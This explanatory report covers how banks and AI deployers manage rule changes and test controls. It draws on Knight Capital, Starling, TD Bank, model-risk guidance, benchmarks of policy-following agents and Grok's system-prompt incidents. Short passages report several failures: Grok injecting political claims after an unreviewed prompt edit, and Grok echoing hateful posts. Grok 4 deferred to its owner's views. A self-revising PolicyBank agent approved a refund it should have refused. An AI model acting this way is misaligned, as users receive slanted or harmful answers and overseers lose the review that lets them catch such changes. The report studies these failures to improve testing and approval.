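The cutover is when a live system switches from the old rule to the new one. Beforehand, a firm can run both versions on the same cases, let only one act, and compare the results. Firms that check their own reporting logic against DRR do something similar. A firm can also send its output to a test copy of the system that will receive it. According to ISDA (2022), BNP Paribas did this before DRR launched by submitting data to a testing simulator at DTCC, a trade repository operator.

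When a rule changes, testers need to work out in advance which cases should give different results under the old and new versions. In the fee example, these are only fees charged from 1 March onwards and disputed 61 to 90 days later. The first such dispute can't arrive before 1 May, so if the bank goes live on 1 March and monitors only real disputes, a system that still has the old limit will appear correct for two months. If a system instead gives 90 days to every fee, the error will show up much sooner, when someone disputes a fee from mid-December. To catch the old limit before it affects a real dispute, testers need invented cases with dates in May.

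A firm can install new logic before the effective date if a condition keeps it inactive until then. In the fee example, the charge date can serve as that condition, because in February no customer has a fee from March. A rule that depends on the date of the decision needs a switch tied to the clock. The firm then has to decide which time zone applies and how to handle a case that is still open at midnight. It also has to confirm that every server has the new version.

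The bank can't remove the old limit on 1 March either. Between 30 April and 29 May, a fee from 28 February is 61 to 90 days old, and the bank would refuse a dispute about it only under the old limit. From 30 May, the bank would refuse a dispute about any fee charged before March under either limit, so developers can remove the old one from the program that handles new disputes. The old limit should stay in the bitemporal table, because customers may still complain about earlier decisions.

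If the new version is faulty, developers can return the live system to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. This is riskier after a rule change than after an ordinary software update, because the earlier version contains the earlier rule. If the bank went back to its old software in May, it would refuse the fee from 2 March. The bank may do better to pause automatic decisions and have staff handle disputes until developers have repaired the new version. A rollback also doesn't undo decisions the faulty version has already made, so someone has to find and correct those.

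### Knight Capital

The server that Knight Capital's technician missed in July 2012 was only one cause of the firm's loss on 1 August. Knight had also left an old function, Power Peg, in its order router, and a rollback made matters worse. The router took in customers' orders, which the SEC calls parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges to fill them. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, it moved the counter earlier in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

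The new code in 2012 handled retail investors' orders for the New York Stock Exchange's program. It reused Power Peg's flag, a setting that came with each order. Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code, so that the flag would no longer activate it. The installation began on 27 July, on a few servers at a time. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on the router, although other groups at the firm had procedures for their work, and it didn't require a second technician to check the installation.

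Installing a change in stages can expose a fault while it is still small. It probably could not have done so at Knight, because the exchange's program did not start until 1 August and the servers presumably had no flagged orders to process before then. The first warning came at about 8:01 that morning, when the router processed orders for pre-market trading and an internal system began sending e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

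After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent child orders continuously for every parent order it had received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the exchanges had already filled the parent orders, but the router did not receive this information. Within 45 minutes Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not shown on the monitoring screen or connected to anything that could stop the orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

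Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they restored the old software on the seven servers where the new code was working correctly. They did not change the incoming orders, which still carried the flag, and in the old software the flag activated Power Peg, so those seven servers developed the same fault as the eighth.

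The SEC names several steps that could have prevented this. A second person could have checked the installation, and Knight could have monitored the e-mails and tested Power Peg again in 2005. Having a second person check the installation would have taken the least work, and it would have caught the mistake if that person had looked at all eight servers. Deleting Power Peg when Knight stopped using it would have been more thorough, because neither the missed server nor the rollback could then have reactivated it.

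Other controls could have limited the loss whatever its cause. The SEC criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and for having no firm-wide limit that automatically stopped trading. It also found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' market access.

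An incident less than a year earlier could have prompted Knight to add such controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a checklist item, but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

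## How financial firms test that a control works

Once a new rule takes effect, the hypothetical bank needs evidence that its control for fee disputes works. A control can fail in its design or in its operation. If the bank's procedure gives customers 90 days to dispute any fee, the design is wrong, and staff who follow it will still accept a dispute over the fee from 20 February. If the procedure has the correct limit for each fee but staff skip the date check on busy days, the control fails in its operation.

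Auditors test a control's design and operation separately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, explains how in *AS 2201*. The standard applies to controls over financial reporting, but the distinction is useful for any control. To test the design, an auditor asks staff how the control works, watches them carry it out and reads the documents, often while following one transaction from start to finish. To test the operation, the auditor can also repeat the control, in this case by counting the days since the charge and comparing the result with the bank's decision. The PCAOB ranks repeating the control as the strongest of these kinds of evidence and asking staff as the weakest, and it does not accept staff's answers alone.

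The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control itself before concluding that it works, even if they found no errors in the accounts. The same caution makes sense for fee disputes, since a customer the bank wrongly refuses may believe the refusal and never complain.

A control that worked in March may have stopped working by November, so tests spread over a longer period give better evidence. An auditor who tests in the summer but reports on the controls as of year-end has to find out what changed in between. If the company replaced a control during the year, the auditor can skip the old one when judging the controls at year-end, provided the new one has run long enough to test. But if the auditor relies on the old control for the earlier months' figures, they have to test it too. Similarly, anyone who wants to know whether the bank decided all its disputes correctly in 2027 has to test both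 the 60-day and the 90-day limits.

### How many cases to check

When people carry out a control, a tester usually checks a sample of the cases they handled. The tester needs a complete list of cases, because the sample can't reveal disputes that the software lost if the list leaves them out. The tester should also pick from the list at random, because a sample picked by a manager may contain only cases that were handled well.

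The size of the sample depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to demonstrate. Suppose the control fails in 5 percent of cases. A randomly chosen case is then correct with probability 0.95, two are both correct with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and *n* are all correct with probability 0.95ⁿ. With 59 cases, this probability falls just below 5 percent. So if all 59 are correct, either the failure rate is below 5 percent or the tester has had a piece of luck that happens less than one time in twenty. Testers call this 95 percent confidence. Solving for *n* gives the general formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

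n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − failure rate)

The table shows the results, rounded up to whole cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed, 90% confidence | Clean cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 22 | 29 |
| 5% or more | 45 | 59 |
| 1% or more | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The formula applies only if the tester finds no failures. With one failure, the tester would need 93 cases instead of 59 to support "below 5 percent" at 95 percent confidence. The tester should choose the larger sample beforehand, because adding cases after a failure until the sample passes makes the stated confidence too high. The PCAOB accepts that a control can fail occasionally and still be effective. It also asks for more evidence when the risk is higher, for instance because an account has a history of errors or the control requires difficult judgments.

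A clean sample can also be misleading after a rule change, because it measures the average failure rate over all cases. Suppose the new limit changes the answer in only 2 percent of the bank's fee disputes. A system that still applies the old limit gets all of these wrong and the rest right. A random sample of 59 disputes has a 30 percent chance of containing none of them, and the system would then pass. The tester would correctly conclude that fewer than 5 percent of decisions are wrong, but the bank would be refusing every customer the new rule was meant to help. The tester therefore needs a separate sample of the affected disputes, or invented ones if there are too few.

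### Testing an automated control once

Sampling makes sense for people because they may decide the same case differently on different days. A program that contains only a date comparison gives the same answer each time, so a tester learns no more from running one case 59 times than from running it once. The test needs to cover each part of the logic instead. For the fee limit, four cases cover most of it. A fee charged on 28 February should pass on day 60 and fail on day 61, and a fee charged on 1 March should pass on day 90 and fail on day 91.

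The PCAOB allows auditors to use this property in a method it calls benchmarking. An auditor tests a fully automated control once to establish a baseline, and in later years may rely on that result without repeating the test. The auditor still has to check every year that the conditions for relying on it hold. The PCAOB implies the first condition in the table by limiting the method to entirely automated controls, and discusses the others explicitly.

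| Condition | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | An employee decides cases in which the charge date is unclear |
| The program has not changed | A developer alters how the program counts days |
| The tables and settings it uses are still correct | Someone enters 1 April as the start date instead of 1 March |
| Controls over program changes, access and computer operations work | A developer can change the live program without approval |

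An auditor can confirm that a program is unchanged by looking at a report of when developers last compiled it, or turned its source code into the version that runs. This check misses changes to data the program depends on, such as the table of rates in the PCAOB's example of an interest calculation. The bank's fee limits are also in a table, so the move from 60 to 90 days might not change the program's compilation date. A new entry in the table should therefore trigger new tests.

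A baseline also becomes less reliable with age. For example, a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts may stop working when the company starts recording credits as negative amounts. The PCAOB lets the auditor decide when to test again. *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, from the trade publication SAPinsider, gives three years as the usual interval, with an earlier test after significant configuration changes. It adds that auditors typically don't use benchmarking in high-risk areas such as revenue.

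The conditions have to hold wherever the program runs. A test on one of Knight Capital's seven updated servers would not have shown whether the eighth worked. An AI assistant is even harder to test, because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

### Planted names and Starling Bank

Random samples are almost useless for testing sanctions screening. Hardly any customers are on a sanctions list, so a sample of 299 will probably contain none who are, and the software will raise no alerts whether or not it works.

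Firms can test a control by planting cases whose correct result they know, which is called a seeded test. To test sanctions screening software, they create fictitious customers with names and birth dates from the sanctions list and check whether each one causes an alert. They then vary the entries by swapping first and last names, changing a letter or using a different transliteration from Arabic or Russian. They also include innocent people with similar names, since software that raised an alert for everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. After an update to the list, they plant one of the new names to confirm that the update has reached the software.

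Planting a listed name could have exposed an error at the British online bank Starling. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a configuration error from July 2017 meant that the bank compared its individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. A name chosen at random from the full list would have had only about a 1.3 percent chance of being among those 39.

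Starling had no formal method for testing the screening system, either when it was installed or later, and no record that anyone had tested it. It also didn't track how many alerts the system produced. From 1 July 2022 to 30 January 2023, the system raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers, and the bank only noticed during a review that began in January 2023. After correcting the error, Starling screened its 3.5 million active customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. Most such alerts are usually false, but the jump from zero shows that counting them could have revealed the problem. At least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account.

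The fault was mainly in the design. The software worked as configured, so an auditor who checked only that it had run on schedule would have found nothing wrong. The FCA had raised the problem in March 2021. It told Starling that the bank's policy promised screening against British, EU, UN and American lists, but in practice the bank used only the records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain unnoticed, and the FCA found little explanation of why.

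The review also found that Starling screened customers every 14 days, and only after opening their accounts, so a newly listed person could have kept using an account for up to two weeks. It checked payments with a tool meant for screening customers, and it didn't check all international payments. Starling later moved to daily customer screening, scheduled regular tests of the configuration, began tracking alert numbers and introduced version control for the lists. Outside testers judged the customer screening effective in November 2023 and the payment screening effective in March 2024.

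Starling also broke a rule that applied only to it. In September 2021 the FCA, with the bank's agreement, barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Nobody told the engineers who had to change the systems about the requirement, and the bank set up no formal program to monitor its compliance. One control failed to update correctly and let 294 people open accounts after Starling had closed their earlier ones over concerns about financial crime. In total the bank opened 54,359 accounts in breach of the requirement. New breaches fell sharply after it introduced daily automated checks in 2023, but it did not report a month without any until April 2024. The FCA fined Starling about £29 million for both sets of failings.

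### Alert thresholds and TD Bank

Banks also monitor transactions for signs of money laundering. Their software applies rules, called scenarios, and alerts an investigator when a transaction or series of transactions meets a scenario's conditions. For example, a scenario might raise an alert when an account receives at least two transfers totaling $10,000 or more within five business days.

Testers can check that the software applies this threshold correctly by running invented transactions through it and confirming that $9,999 produces no alert and $10,000 does. This tests the control's operation. To test its design, they can have investigators review a sample of real activity just below the threshold, say between $8,000 and $9,999. If much of it is suspicious, the threshold is too high. A bank that reviews only its existing alerts can learn which were false alarms but not what suspicious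 activity it missed.

*Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes this mistake among many others at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In earlier years, the bank adjusted its monitoring scenarios mainly to reduce false alarms and paid little attention to missed cases. After its internal auditors found in 2018 that some high-risk countries were missing from the relevant scenarios, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. Staff could therefore remove countries from monitoring but not add any.

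TD Bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, shows that an old threshold can be useless for a new product. The bank launched Zelle for personal accounts in 2017 and in 2020 added it to scenarios designed for wire transfers, including the one with the $10,000 threshold described above. But Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. If that limit applied to each sender, one person could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit to the same account within five business days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios, while its customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions between 2017 and 2023. Testing the scenarios with a few made-up Zelle payments of typical size would have revealed the mismatch.

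Other scenarios weren't running at all. In 2011 managers paused one for large cash deposits in business accounts, and it stayed off for at least ten years. FinCEN estimates that this scenario would have produced more than 150 alerts about a single group of customers. From late 2016 to the end of 2019 the bank allowed no changes to its scenarios during a software upgrade that it had expected to finish in October 2017. It then decided to replace the software and added no new scenarios to the old system for another four years.

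The largest gap was that the bank's software missed entire types of transaction. It did not monitor 98 percent of domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that American banks use for wages and bill payments. An internal assessment reported the gap in 2017. Later assessments wrongly stated that the software covered these payments, because nobody had traced which transactions reached it. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024.

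The bank finally saw the gaps clearly in 2023, when it compared the old software with its replacement, much as a firm might run two versions of a rule on the same cases before switching. Over five and a half months, the new software would have covered about $1 trillion more in wire transfers. Managers discussed the difference in at least four presentations but, according to FinCEN, did not tell regulators or add temporary controls. Nobody acted on the result until a regulator learned of the gaps.

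In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges, including conspiracy to launder money, and agreed with the Department of Justice to pay $1.8 billion. The bank neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's order that go beyond its plea. The Department of Justice says the bank added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 through 2022, but FinCEN mentions a dozen added between 2013 and 2015. Both agencies describe years when the bank's products changed but its monitoring largely did not.

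### Guidance for models, and the tools it leaves out

Banks also use statistical models, for example to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. There may be no single correct answer to check each output against, so testers have to judge whether the model's estimates are good enough. From 2011 the main American guidance on this was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaces a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

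SR 26-2 describes validation as finding out whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. Validators examine the model's assumptions, data and design, and compare its outputs with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. They normally do this before the bank uses the model. If the bank can't wait, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. Validators need enough expertise and independence to criticize the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

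The bank should validate a model before launch and keep checking afterward that it still performs well as the bank's products, clients, data and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank should adjust or rebuild it. TD Bank's launch of Zelle is the sort of change that should prompt a check. The regulators expect more thorough work on models that affect large portfolios or help the bank meet regulatory requirements.

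The guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies say they will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also covers fewer systems than its title may suggest. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The regulators also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and expect banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management.

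SR 26-2 would probably cover a statistical model that the hypothetical bank uses to estimate which disputes are fraudulent. It would not cover the code that picks the 60-day or 90-day limit, because that code applies a fixed rule, or an assistant that explains the limit to customers, because it uses generative AI. A tester can check the code with a few well-chosen cases, so leaving it out is easy to justify. A few cases are not enough to check the assistant, and for now the bank has to work out how to test it without this guidance.

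The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is one of the three agencies behind SR 26-2. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would "in the near future" ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have done so.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and testing is one of its 16 components. It bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model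 that only drafts internal documents. An assistant that can refund a fee would need stricter controls than one that only explains the deadline. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

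## Rules written into the prompt

Editing the system prompt is usually the quickest way to change an assistant's rule, but a mistake in the edit can reach customers just as quickly. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that editing the prompt can quickly alter a model's behavior without a full update.

### What an edit reaches and what it misses

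A language model keeps no memory between messages, so each time a customer writes, the bank's software sends it the system prompt and the whole conversation so far. If the software attaches the current prompt every time, an edit takes effect with the customer's next message, but if it attaches the prompt saved when the conversation began, a customer who leaves a chat open overnight continues to get answers based on the old rule. Even with the new prompt, the model receives its earlier reply that the limit is 60 days and may repeat that figure.

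A cache of finished answers to common questions can keep returning "60 days" after the prompt changes, until someone clears it. Many providers also cache their processing of a prompt's opening text to save computing costs, and reuse it when another request starts with exactly the same text. This second kind of cache doesn't preserve an old rule, because an edited prompt no longer matches.

When a rule changes, every copy of the prompt needs the same edit. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page where the company publishes prompts for its Claude apps, notes that updates to them do not apply to the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the model. A bank that builds on the API therefore maintains its own prompt, and if its telephone team has copied that prompt for a voice assistant, the bank has two to maintain.

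The old rule may also remain elsewhere in the model's instructions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes coming across a separate set of instructions in Claude's apps. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, but the model could still describe the rules for using it. When Willison asked why, the model answered that the app adds a separate block of text for each enabled feature. Models don't always describe their own instructions accurately, though Anthropic does confirm that it publishes only one version of the core prompt. At the bank, someone could correct the main prompt and miss a "60 days" in the description of the tool that files disputes.

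Finally, editing the prompt does not change the model's training. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, a 2025 study of models trained on a policy, found that how well the models followed altered rules in the prompt depended on how they had been trained. Anthropic uses a prompt to correct outdated knowledge in Claude Opus 5. In a notice that Willison quotes, Anthropic tells the model about a suspension under export controls that happened after its training data ended. Anthropic instructs the model not to deny the suspension and to check for newer information when it can search, because the facts may have changed again.

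### The fee limit as a prompt edit

Suppose an employee of the hypothetical bank adds this sentence to the prompt on 1 March 2027:

> The limit for disputing a fee is now 90 days.

On 10 May the assistant will probably accept the dispute about the fee from 20 February, which it should refuse. The word "now" gives the model no date to compare with the charge. If the old sentence is still in the prompt, the model also has two limits and no way to choose between them. A better edit replaces the old sentence:

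> For a fee charged on or after 1 March 2027, accept a dispute raised within 90 days of the charge. For a fee charged before 1 March 2027, accept a dispute raised within 60 days of the charge. The day after the charge is day 1. If you do not know the charge date, look it up before you answer. Today's date is 10 May 2027.

The bank can install this text in February, as it could program code that tests the charge date. Software has to fill in the last sentence each day because a model has no clock. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 has a similar placeholder for the current date a few lines from the end. Willison notes that this position makes sense for caching because the long text before it stays the same.

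The same Anthropic prompt contains a real applicability condition. It forbids the model to reproduce song lyrics and poems unless they were first published before 1929. The model must rely on its own information about a work's date, not the user's claim, and decline if the date is uncertain. The bank's prompt needs a similar instruction, or a customer who misremembers when the bank charged the fee could get the longer limit.

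### How reliably models follow a policy in the prompt

The best-known test of how well agents follow rules in a prompt is tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The airline version begins with the current date and time, followed by rules such as listing the details of a booking change and getting an explicit "yes" before making it. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) gives a complete example of Claude Sonnet 4 failing with this policy in its prompt. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks in the later version, tau2-bench, require the agent to refuse a request, while others require it to make the right change. The agent passes only if the final database is correct and its conversation meets the stated requirements.

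Choi and colleagues ran tasks several times to measure how consistently agents succeed. On the ordinary airline tasks, with the policy in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 62 percent of single attempts but had only a 44 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 66 and 58 percent. Both models did better on the retail tasks, where the figures were 87 and 75 percent for Claude and 82 and 70 percent for Gemini. The researchers had set the models to vary their output as little as possible, but the simulated customers, also played by a language model, may have caused some of the variation.

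The airline scores somewhat understate the models' performance. Seven of the 50 tasks have an expected answer that contradicts the written policy, so an agent can fail them by following the text. In the telecom version, the leading agents already passed about 98 percent of tasks. Models newer than these two may also be more consistent. But the policy stays the same throughout tau-bench, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an assistant can handle an amendment.

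Models follow rules less reliably as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in simulated 50-turn conversations where users set rules of style or format, such as a maximum length. With one rule, given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last. With three rules given at the start, it fell by 38 percent, and when users added the rules one at a time, it fell by 63 percent. Gemini did best, losing up to 12 percent with one rule and 40 percent with rules added over time.

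The answers were scored by an LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's answers. The judge was right about 94 percent of the time when tested on answers already known to be correct or incorrect, and it mostly erred by rejecting answers that followed the rule. Those errors would lower the scores at every turn but wouldn't explain why they fell. Style rules are simpler than a fee policy, so the figures don't apply directly to a bank.

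### Instructions that change in mid-conversation

When users in Canaverde and colleagues' simulations replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, then often declined faster than the first time. It may therefore help a bank to have its software repeat an important rule late in a long chat, as well as when the rule changes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, looked more closely at what happens when a requirement changes. They gave eight models 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use, each in several forms. In one task, a user wants the price of four bags and then proposes two instead. The answer is $150 if the user then accepts the change and remains $300 if the user rejects it. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

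| What the user does | Task in one message | Task spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the task without changes | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Also asks two clarifying questions | – | 51.0 |
| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2 | 47.4 |

The revised tasks were not much harder in themselves. When a single message stated the revised task without mentioning the old requirement, the models got 90.9 percent right. Wrong answers often contained the rejected or replaced requirement. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat what someone has mentioned as still in effect.

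The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 75 percent of the revised programming tasks when they were stated directly, and 42 percent when the message gave the old task followed by the change. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well with both wordings. When tasks were spread over several messages, it solved 62 percent of those in which the user changed a requirement and 61 percent of those that stayed the same. Spreading the tasks out lowered its score far more than changing a requirement did, since it solved 95 percent when everything was in one message.

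This gives the bank a reason to rewrite the passage about the fee limit instead of adding a correction below it. The bank can also remove the 60-day limit from the prompt at the end of May, when it stops affecting new disputes. Once the assistant has collected the facts of a complicated dispute, the software could send them with the current rule in one fresh message, so the model doesn't have to pick them out of a long chat.

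### PolicyBank

Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank for policies that misstate what the company requires, such as the airline's $50 rule for delayed flights. It lets an agent use feedback to correct how it interprets such a policy.

Choi and colleagues took their test cases from tau-bench tasks whose expected answers, as others had found, contradicted the policy document. They treated the answers as what the company requires and the document as flawed, although one would normally correct the answers. They found four gaps affecting ten tasks. The $50 rule contained a condition that didn't belong there. Two other rules lacked an exception, so an agent couldn't switch a passenger between two New York airports or replace a broken chair with an identical one. The fourth rule limited insured cancellations to "health or weather reasons", although the expected answers also allowed others, such as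 a conflict with work. The researchers wrote three versions of each task, one simpler, one with different details and one more complicated, which made 30 new tasks.

PolicyBank keeps a set of notes on what the agent may do with each of its tools. Each note covers when it applies, what to check, who is eligible, what to do, and how its guidance differs from the written policy. The agent looks up the relevant notes during the conversation. After each task, a developer reports whether the agent succeeded and what it should have done. A second language model reads the conversation and this feedback, then adds a note, revises one, or leaves the notes alone, while the policy document stays unchanged.

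The table gives success rates on the new tasks, in percent.

| Domain and model | Policy in prompt, one attempt | Policy in prompt, four in a row | PolicyBank, one attempt | PolicyBank, four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 0 | 74 | 48 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 9 | 72 | 40 |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 0 | 83 | 55 |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 22 | 78 | 67 |

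When the researchers gave Gemini their own corrections of the airline policy, it succeeded on 90 percent of the new tasks. PolicyBank raised the success rate from 1 to 74 percent, closing 82 percent of the gap, which is the paper's headline figure. When Gemini had to succeed four times in a row, it reached 48 percent with PolicyBank and 87 percent with the human corrections, so PolicyBank closed only 55 percent of the gap.

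Much of the improvement depended on the developer's explanations. When told only whether it had succeeded or failed, Gemini scored 31 percent in one attempt and never succeeded four times in a row. The developer has to know the correct rule, at least for the case at hand. The new tasks also came directly after the task the developer explained, so the experiment doesn't show how well the notes work over months of other changes.

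### Learning from feedback or approving first

In finance, someone other than the author typically approves a change before it affects customers. An agent that revises its own notes skips this step, which can be dangerous. In one of the airline examples, PolicyBank responded to feedback on the insurance rule by broadening its note so far that the agent later allowed a cancellation it should have refused. The mistake was harmless in a test, but a live agent would have paid out a refund. After feedback on the mistake, PolicyBank wrote a third version that separated unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

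It isn't clear that the third version was right. Choi and colleagues describe the intended rule in one place as covering "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", but their full correction accepts any reason the customer states. One of their tasks expects the agent to accept "change of plans", which sounds voluntary. At a bank, someone with authority would have to decide which rule is right, because more feedback from developers who disagree would only keep changing the note back and forth.

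Feedback can also be one-sided. Customers complain when they don't get a refund but rarely when they get one they shouldn't have, so an agent that learned from complaints would tend to approve too many refunds. TD Bank had a similar problem when it adjusted its monitoring mainly to reduce false alarms.

The argument for learning from feedback is that waiting for approval also has a downside, because the agent repeats an error the company already knows about until someone approves a correction. Choi and colleagues also argue that editing a policy is easy, and that most of the effort goes into finding the faulty clause and working out how to fix it. Their agent does this work and leaves notes that a person can read.

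The two approaches are compatible. Choi and colleagues propose a workflow in which a trusted developer gives the feedback before the agent is deployed. A bank could let the agent draft a revised note, then test the note on earlier cases and have compliance approve it before the agent uses it with customers. If the existing rule is causing serious harm, the agent could pass the affected cases to staff until the revised note is approved.

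### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' posts on X, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change got around xAI's review process for prompt changes, and the company didn't name the person or explain how they did it. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February.

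xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the software that prepares Grok's input added outdated instructions to the prompt at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. These included a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directions to match a post's tone and reply like a human. xAI said they led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The update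 was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot on X.

Reviewing prompt edits might not have prevented this, because the change came through other software. Old instructions became active again, much as Knight Capital's old trading code had. To catch such a change, a company has to compare the full text the model receives before and after every software update, and test the model's replies.

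Publishing the prompts didn't expose the problem either. Willison found that the sentence about political correctness was missing from the history of Grok's published prompts, and criticized xAI for updating that history by hand. xAI had also deliberately changed the prompt that week, adding an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to Fortune. xAI blames the outdated lines, but outsiders can't fully separate the effects of two changes made so close together.

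Afterwards xAI deleted the outdated instructions, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt. It also said it had simulated the posts that triggered the bad replies and added checks before release. Later in July, xAI addressed another problem, this one in the newer Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. As Willison (2025) reports, xAI added a line requiring "independent analysis", and this time the edit was visible on GitHub.

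### What the published prompts show

Of the nine leading AI developers examined in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts. When the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, xAI hadn't updated its published prompts since December 2025, so either the prompts hadn't changed for months or xAI had stopped publishing the changes. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

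Anthropic has published the prompts for its apps since August 2024 and dates each version. Its page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from 15 October 2025 and a revision from 18 January 2026. Willison turned these pages into a public version history of the sentences Anthropic added or removed. It shows that the ban on song lyrics became much stricter in September 2026, days after news that two music publishers were suing the company. But the version Anthropic publishes for current models applies only to some chats with web search turned off, so readers can learn when a rule appeared in that version, but not exactly which instructions produced a particular answer.

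### Version number, effective date and rollback

A prompt is a text file, so a bank can give each version a number and record who approved it. The number is useful only if it covers everything the software sends to the model besides the conversation, including tool descriptions and text added by other programs. In July 2025, a version number covering only Grok's main prompt would not have helped anyone find the outdated lines.

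The bank can write a rule's effective date into the prompt, as in the better fee edit, and the model will usually apply it, but this isn't guaranteed. For more certainty, ordinary software can use the charge date to look up the limit in the bank's bitemporal table and insert only that limit into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to choose between two rules.

Rolling back to an earlier prompt takes minutes, but it restores every sentence in that prompt. If the bank returns to February's version just to fix the tone, the old fee limit comes back too. Keeping the fee rule in a separate block avoids this. Open conversations also still contain replies written under the withdrawn version, so the bank may have to close them or have the assistant correct what it told those customers.

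## Rules fetched from a document store

A bank has more rules than it can comfortably fit in a prompt, so it may keep them in a document store, from which its assistant fetches only the passages that seem relevant to each question. To change a rule, an employee adds or replaces a document without changing the prompt or the model. The assistant's answer then depends on whether a search program finds the right version of the rule.

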